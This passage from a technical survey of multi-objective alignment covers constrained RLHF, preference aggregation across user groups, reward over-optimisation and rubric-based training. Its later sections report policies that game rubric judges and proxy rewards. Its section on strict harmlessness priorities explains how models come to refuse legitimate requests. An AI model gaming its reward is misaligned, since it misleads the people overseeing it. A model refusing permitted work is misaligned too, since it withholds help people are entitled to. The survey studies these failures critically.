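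A more direct test of the constraint compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results, and none of the fixed weights matched Safe RLHF on both objectives together. In the convex case, some fixed weight should do just as well. The search may have missed that weight, since it tried nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF may also have benefited from changing the weight during training, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

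Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta used a simpler rule in the same year. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each producing a score between 0 and 1. For prompt $x$ and response $y$, the combined reward was

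$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x, y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(x, y) < 0.15, \\ R_{\text{help}}(x, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training then rescaled this reward and added a KL penalty. The rule requires no multiplier, and it applies to each response instead of to an average.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. The tags on risky prompts provided a second safeguard.

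The rule also differs from a true priority. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count even as a tie-breaker, so a bare refusal and a safe, informative answer with equal safety scores get the same reward. On other prompts, the rule compares scores that measure different things. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

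### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly kept the average limit and tried to make it more reliable. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Safe RLHF's formulation the "standard constrained RLHF objective". *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian method's guarantees hold only for an average over training. Without the KL penalty, the best policy in the earlier example always answers in full when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always refuses when $\lambda$ is above 1. During training, $\lambda$ hovers around 1, so the policy switches between answering and refusing. The average over many steps can meet the limit, but the developer has to release a single policy.

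The paper's remedy is a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\!\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

In the example with the KL penalty, any fixed $\lambda$ above 1.22 makes a 10% rate of full answers optimal. At $\lambda = 5$, an ordinary weighted sum would make the model refuse almost every time, while this penalty keeps the rate at 10%. The developer therefore only needs to choose a large enough weight. The penalty still limits average harm, not the harm of each response.

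Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, account for uncertainty in the measured average cost. They train under a pessimistic version of the limit, then check whether an upper confidence bound on the finished model's cost falls within the limit. A model that meets the limit only by luck in a small sample should fail this test. They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

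A limit can also apply without any retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and searches only for the multiplier. This is possible because the best policy for each $\lambda$ has a closed form. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda d,$$

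where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. This function is convex in $\lambda$, and its slope is $d$ minus the average cost of the corresponding policy. A developer can estimate it from samples of the frozen model.

The simplest way to use the result is to generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. In the paper's experiments, this was the best of the inference-time methods and performed nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model. Applying the same multiplier token by token is a heuristic with no exact guarantee.

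The methods in these studies make the limit easier to enforce and change, but the studies provide much less evidence about large models. The *Robust General Utility* experiment used a language model with only 70 million parameters and relied on reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project.

### What an average limit allows

Suppose severe harm counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the limit on average harm is 0.01. A model that answers a million requests can give 10,000 severely harmful responses and still meet the limit.

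The problem is worse if costs can be negative, as they can in Safe RLHF, because making safe responses even safer can then offset harmful ones. A model with a cost of −10 on 65% of its responses and +10 on the other 35% has an average cost of −3, which satisfies even the stricter limit that Dai and colleagues used.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit made the model no safer, because it already met that limit.

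Their method, RePO, penalises only positive costs. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - \lambda \max(0,\ C(x, y))\big]$$

minus the KL penalty. The maximum is now inside the average, so a very safe response can't cancel an unsafe one. In training, safe responses affect only the helpfulness part of the update, while unsafe ones also incur the cost penalty.

The average of $\max(0, C)$ is zero only if every response is safe. No policy can bring it below zero, so Slater's condition fails and there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the limit exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore raise $\lambda$ with each violation, up to a cap, and never lower it. In the example with the full answer and the refusal, $\lambda = 2$ leaves 45 full answers in a million and $\lambda = 3$ leaves 2 in a billion, but no finite value eliminates them.

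They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness in sequence.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness reward | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
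| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF result on Llama is the clearest evidence of compensation. Its average cost was well below zero, yet the cost model classed 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO did much better without lowering the helpfulness reward, but some of its responses were still unsafe. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated around 30% of RePO's responses unsafe.

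RePO also had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF on both models, so a stricter average limit might have produced part of the gain. A comparison at equal average cost would show how much the per-response penalty contributes. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues also compared RePO with models trained and released by other teams, which may have differed from RePO in more than the constraint.

### Limits on rare events

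A developer could instead limit the probability of a severe response. This probability is the average of a score that is 1 for a severe response and 0 otherwise, so the Lagrangian method still applies, and there are no negative scores to offset the harm. The limit has to be small enough, though, and a limit such as one in a million is hard to train for or verify.

For a model at that limit, about one in every 2,000 batches of 512 responses would contain a severe response. The other batches would provide no evidence of a problem for adjusting the multiplier. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million test responses with no severe ones.

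Concentrating on the prompts where harm is likely reduces the number of test responses needed. *Llama 2* describes safety as a "long-tail problem", caused by a small number of very specific cases. If one prompt in a thousand is adversarial and all severe harm comes from those prompts, an overall rate of one in a million is a rate of one in a thousand on adversarial prompts. About 3,000 clean responses to adversarial prompts would then be enough. This only works if the test prompts resemble the attacks that real users will try.

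Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst 1% of responses, known as the conditional value at risk. The model that scored −10 on 65% of its responses and +10 on the rest averages +10 on its worst 1%, so it would fail a limit of zero. An estimate based on so few responses is again noisy.

Finally, a fair defence of the average limit is that a fixed weight gives no better protection. A model trained with a weight of 1.22 on harm may also produce 10,000 severe responses in a million, but the developer cannot tell this from the weight. With an explicit limit, the developer can see that 0.01 is too high and lower it. Checks outside the model can reduce the harm further, and Dai and colleagues recommend screening before and after the model responds. A filter that caught 99% of severe responses would reduce the 10,000 to 100.

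### Why a strict priority can lead to refusals

Refusing is nearly always the most harmless response. If a bread recipe scores 0.999 on harmlessness and a refusal scores 0.9995, a strict priority on harmlessness selects the refusal, however useful the recipe is. Scores from a neural network almost never tie exactly, so the second objective has practically no influence.

A strict limit on every response can have the same effect when the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose 990,000 of a million requests are innocent, and the cost model wrongly flags 2% of good answers to them. The limit would then block 19,800 good answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects per-response limits partly for the related reason that training would depend on the single worst violation, which makes it brittle.

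*Llama 2* reports that as Meta added more safety data, the model refused more legitimate requests, although its average helpfulness score stayed about the same. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. So a stable average helpfulness score, like RePO's, doesn't rule out a rise in refusals on particular kinds of request.

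One good reply is to measure harm more coarsely. If responses are simply safe or unsafe, the bread recipe and the refusal tie on harm, and the policy can choose between them on helpfulness. It then gives the most helpful safe answer, as most people would want. The conditioned reward in the GDPO experiments had a similar structure, rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. The difficulty is now at the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small labelling error can reverse the choice.

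A developer can also add a second limit, such as requiring that the model wrongly refuse at most 1% of innocent requests. Each limit has its own multiplier, which training raises when the model breaks that limit. If both multipliers keep growing, the model probably can't meet both limits at once. The developer then has to relax one of them or improve the model's ability to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. Training on a weighted sum would have produced some compromise without any warning that the limits might conflict.

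## Who sets the trade-off, and from what information

Every method so far needs someone to supply a weight, a limit or an order of priority. Researchers in MOO call this person the decision-maker and distinguish three modes, according to when the decision-maker states a preference:

- In the a priori mode, the decision-maker states it before the search, which returns one solution.
- In the a posteriori mode, the search returns a set of Pareto optimal solutions and the decision-maker picks one.
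- In the interactive mode, the decision-maker looks at partial results and adjusts the preference, and the search continues.

Training on a single weighted sum is an a priori method, since it requires choosing the weights before knowing which trade-offs are possible. Picking one of HaM's five policies is a posteriori, since the choice comes after the policies are trained. Safe RLHF resembled the interactive mode, since it ran in three rounds with a stricter limit on harm after the first.

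Several parties set the trade-off for a language model. The developer chooses weights and limits and writes the annotators' instructions. A company that deploys the model may pick one of several versions, and users can choose for themselves if the model accepts a preference vector. The annotators' influence is easier to overlook because nobody records how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness when they pick the better of two responses overall. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends stating explicitly whose judgements define success and how the model should respond when people disagree.

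### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Developers usually pool all the judgements and fit one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. If $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share against all the responses in the set $\mathcal{A}$, with 1/2 for the comparison with itself:

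$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero (and ignoring a small penalty on large scores) gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b).$$

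The left side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of users value responses A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Each user always chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Value to the worse-off group | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
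| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Here the Borda count agrees with the average. Now suppose everyone values C at 0.9. C has by far the best average, but nobody's choices change, so A still wins. A method that uses only these choices can't distinguish the two populations, so its ranking must be wrong for at least one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context may not contain enough information to rank responses by average value. The Borda and average rankings do match if the disagreement behaves like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

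Their example of a harmful mismatch is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out, although a minority of users badly need the information.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses annotators see. Suppose the developer keeps the original values and adds a response D that everyone values at 0.4. C beats D every time, so its count rises to 0.625, while A's rises only to 0.575. C now wins, even though everyone values A and C the same as before.

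Annotators can exploit the rule too. In the original example, if the 40% falsely report that they prefer C to B, C's count rises to 0.63 and C beats A. Those annotators then get a response they value at 0.5 instead of one they value at 0. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats such strategic reporting as a central difficulty in combining preferences.

Pooling criteria causes a similar problem. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training.

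| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the range is wide where the judgements conflict. The cautious version scores each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Without this caution, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so predicting a range is not enough by itself. The experiment tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained on them. If the developer has recorded which criterion each annotator used, training a separate reward model for each criterion is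 more direct.

### What comparisons can identify

Inconsistent choices can actually help. If people pick the worse response more often when two responses are close in value, the frequency of each choice carries some information about how strongly they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values responses between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. They measure a method by its distortion, the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

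$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$ and 2.53 for $\kappa = 5$. At $\kappa = 5$, even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the average value possible.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound in the limit of unlimited data. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and is unrelated to Nash bargaining. When $\kappa$ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning. With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ or have no bound that depends on $\kappa$ alone, depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so we can't infer from them how much a typical RLHF model loses.

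*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* considers a single expert who has several objectives in mind. The expert can call one option better, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. In the paper's model, the probability of each answer depends on the advantages of one option over the other only through their sum and their spread across objectives. Comparisons therefore identify the summed utility, but not necessarily the objectives themselves:

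- With two objectives, they identify each one except for which is which and an unknown factor in the size of the conflict.
- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

For example, advantages of (2, 0, 1) on three objectives have the same sum and spread as (0.42, 0.42, 2.15). If the advantages for every other pair of options change by the same rotation, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two descriptions.

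A policy that maximises the equally weighted sum of the learned objectives is still optimal for the true sum. But with three objectives and lopsided weights such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the paper guarantees only approximate Pareto optimality. These results depend on the paper's model of how experts answer, and the only demonstration is in a small grid world. Still, they are a good reason to ask annotators about each objective separately, as Safe RLHF did. Ordinary comparisons carry even less information, because they don't let annotators report a conflict.

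### Three rules for combining groups

If the developer records who made each judgement, it becomes possible to fit one reward to each group and then choose openly how to combine them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family of rules that includes the three best-known ones. If group $m$ has weight $q_m$ and gets value $v_m$, the policy maximises

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\sum_m q_m v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

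At $\alpha = 1$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the product $\prod_m v_m^{q_m}$, the Nash bargaining rule on which Nash-MTL is based. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the family picks A when $\alpha$ is above about 0.74 and C when it is below. The average therefore picks A, while the Nash and worst-off rules pick C.

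The weights are a further choice. Zhong and colleagues give every group equal weight, and the average then ties all three responses at 0.5.

Averaging has the best-known formal defence. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that adding up utilities is the only possible rule if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The rule also requires that one unit of value means the same for everyone. The main objection is that averaging can sacrifice a minority, as when it picks A and leaves 40% of users with nothing.

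The worst-off rule makes the egalitarian assumption that a gain for the worst-off group matters more than any loss to others, as long as they don't end up worse off than that group. The developer has to be able to compare the groups' levels, not just their gains, to know which group is worse off. The rule can impose extremely large losses on everyone else. For example, it would let 99% of users fall from 1 to 0.51 to raise the other 1% from 0.50 to 0.51.

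Nash bargaining rests on the four conditions described earlier for Nash-MTL, so it doesn't need comparable units. But it does need a zero point for each group, normally what the group would get without an agreement, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. If we add 1 to every value in the example, A's product is $2^{0.6} \times 1^{0.4} = 1.52$ and C's is 1.5, so the rule now picks A. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for a fixed zero point.

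Reward models trained on comparisons don't provide the information that any of these rules needs. Their zero point is arbitrary, as explained earlier, yet adding 1 to the 40% group's scores makes the worst-off rule pick A. Their units are also doubtful, because reward gaps are small both when a group's members disagree and when they care little. Averaging the learned rewards therefore tends to favour groups whose members agree.

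Small groups also provide few comparisons. Zhong and colleagues treat this much like a multi-task learning problem, in which all groups share a representation of responses and each group has its own small set of coefficients. They prove that sharing the representation can reduce estimation error, but their proof requires many groups and more comparisons from each group than the representation has features.

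### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language models without knowing the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group, subject to the usual KL penalty.

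They tested it on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on both groups in equal numbers predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one in the training data, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

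The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The figures are averages across three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
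| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The second group clearly did worse under the single reward as its share shrank. The benefit of MaxMin-RLHF is less certain. Its reward models seem to have been trained on evenly mixed data, so the fairest comparison is the 1:1 row, where the second group gained 4.3 points. But each pair of groups had only 50 test prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

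The groups' tastes were also partly compatible, since both preferred the new model to the old one. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, but a review can easily be both positive and short. Neither test shows what the method does when one group can gain only if another loses. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

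### Recent experiments with several user groups

Real groups disagree about which models are better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed votes from public leaderboards and found that non-English groups substantially preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall. Choosing at random among a few models, with probabilities that protect the worst-served group, raised that group's win rate and only slightly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. On one leaderboard, LMArena, win rates on the votes used for fitting had differed from those on new votes by about 6%, and this method reduced the gap to 2%. The work ranks existing models and doesn't train new ones.

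*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining rewards from different groups. Its adaptive method kept the worst-served group's alignment score between 0.31 and 0.47 and had a higher average than the alternatives. But the paper describes those minimum scores only as "competitive with or superior to" the others, so the method's main advantage may be its higher average.

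These rules all select one policy for everybody. If each user's group is known, the model can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and everyone gets a value of 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that go further and estimate each user's own weights on a few shared reward components from a handful of their choices, so users set the trade-off without stating it.

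Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes group membership as an input. Groups may overlap, so ten groups could give 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. Their method, GLHF, instead keeps a policy for each group and combines those that apply to the current user. They prove that it matches the distortion bound from Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, measured against the best single policy for each group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the distortion approaches 1.

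They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of the value of its best single policy instead of 78%. Part of this gain comes from extra information, since the Nash policy had no information about who belonged to which group. They also tested it on language model answers, but only on six answers to one question, with ratings generated by a language model.

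The error bound depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so for a group with 1% of users, the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total to get the same bound as for the whole population. The guarantee also covers only groups that the developer listed before training, so an unlisted minority, such as the low-income students in the admissions example, would have no protection of its own.

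## Objectives that are imperfect measurements

GLHF and the other methods for combining groups depend on scores that approximate what people want. Work on MTL and MOO usually takes such scores as given. For a network that labels pixels, a lower labelling error is the goal, or very close to it. In alignment, a reward is a proxy, a measurable objective that can improve without the intended goal being better met. Some goals have no measurement, such as whether advice leaves a user better off a year later.

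### What the measured front leaves out

Suppose a developer compares three models on helpfulness and harmlessness but doesn't measure accuracy.

| Model | Measured helpfulness | Measured harmlessness | Accuracy (not measured) | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

F dominates G on the two measured objectives, so the developer would discard G. But G is only 0.05 worse on each and is more than twice as accurate. If the developer also measured accuracy, G would join E and F on the Pareto front. E and F would stay there because adding an objective can remove a model from the front only if another model ties with it on all the earlier objectives. The front for the two measured objectives omits the model that the developer would probably want most.

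An inaccurate score can also put a dominated model on the Pareto front. If half of E's helpfulness score comes from a confident tone that annotators mistake for knowledge, its real helpfulness is 0.45, and F is better than E on every objective.

### The cost of leaving an objective out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that an incomplete list of objectives can be arbitrarily costly. Their argument starts from four premises:

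- People value $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The proxy covers only $J$ of these attributes, where $J < L$, and increases with each of them.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and the function $C$ increases with every attribute.
- The optimiser raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

If the world settles into a final state under these premises, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

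The minimum may be tolerable, so proving serious harm requires two more premises. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. This can happen when every attribute has diminishing returns. Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. With both premises, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy covers.

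Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that affects four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only the first two. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), which gives a utility of 16. If the optimiser treats the attributes within each pair equally as it raises the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two are 7.07 and the others are zero.

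The starting point matters a lot. Moving to the same end point from (1, 1, 1, 1), where most of the resources are unused, raises the total from 4 to 14.1.

### Whether the premises hold for language models

The premise that objectives compete for resources is the most doubtful. Length is one shared resource, since readers have limited patience and every extra caveat makes the main advice harder to find. But there is no obvious reason why a more accurate answer must be ruder.

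The covariance law from an earlier section gives a more exact test, because it applies to any property of a response, even one that nobody measures. Under a small idealised update, an omitted goal gets worse only if the policy's higher-reward responses tend to do worse on it. That relationship can change during training. For example, added detail may make answers clearer when they are two sentences long but bury the point once they reach ten pages.

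The other premises fit only partly. A model with little training after pretraining probably resembles the start at (1, 1, 1, 1), with room to improve on several goals at once. Training also runs for a fixed number of steps, often with a KL penalty, so it doesn't push the proxy to its maximum. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that omitted goals can suffer, but doesn't prove that they will.

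Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant. A KL penalty is a crude way to do this, because it limits all changes in behaviour, including the ones the developer wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider updating the proxy so it always covers the attributes where a gain is currently worth most. In the example, this means rewarding revenue and engagement at first and stopping when all four attributes reach 5. The developer has to check diversity and well-being to know when to stop, so even attributes outside the proxy need some measurement.

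### Over-optimising one reward model

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons using its "gold" scores, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

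The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fit the gold score, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

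The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ with best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ with reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance with best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

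Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward doesn't fall as the proxy rises. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a systematic preference for long answers, which does more harm as answers get longer.

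Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Rubrics with many criteria

Recent training for open-ended tasks often replaces the single score with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. A language model judge marks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. This is linear scalarisation with perhaps 30 objectives.

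In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures where the judge misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric leaves something out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with three frontier models.

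To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors were passing a criterion when the response met only part of it and accepting a claim that the response only implied.

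The rubric itself caused a second problem that better judging didn't remove. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

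Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model for each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed it to the weighted sum. If 30 criteria have equal weight, an answer that misses an emergency referral loses 3.3 points out of 100 and can regain them by including a reminder to drink water. The researchers tested this by editing 300 of the untrained model's medical answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

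They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same criteria, combined in different ways. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
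| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the score. In a sum of ten equal criteria, satisfying one always adds 0.1. In a group of three, satisfying one adds 0.3 if the other two hold and nothing otherwise. If the other two hold independently with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the average gain is 0.03, so an otherwise poor answer gains much less from satisfying an easy criterion.

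This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the damage, since the wording of the criteria stayed the same. But every version trained with reinforcement learning was still far less appropriate than the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses from the same dataset reached 66.3 on appropriateness, so the topic and the data can't fully explain the damage.

The results also differ by field. Under the weighted sum, the measure of appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The increase in writing is evidence against the idea that optimising measured goals always worsens unmeasured ones, though the paper does not establish the cause. The measurements are also uncertain: without a rubric, one judge preferred the original science model in 1% of comparisons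 and another preferred it in 90%.

### Whether several objectives are safer than one

Peter Vamplew and colleagues have argued since 2018 that aligning AI with human values is a multi-objective problem, and that compressing those values into one number is risky. Separate scores let a developer combine objectives so that a large gain on one can't make up for a severe failure on another. The grouped rubrics support this, as do the per-response limits on harm in the section on constraints. The developer can also see from separate scores which objective is getting worse.

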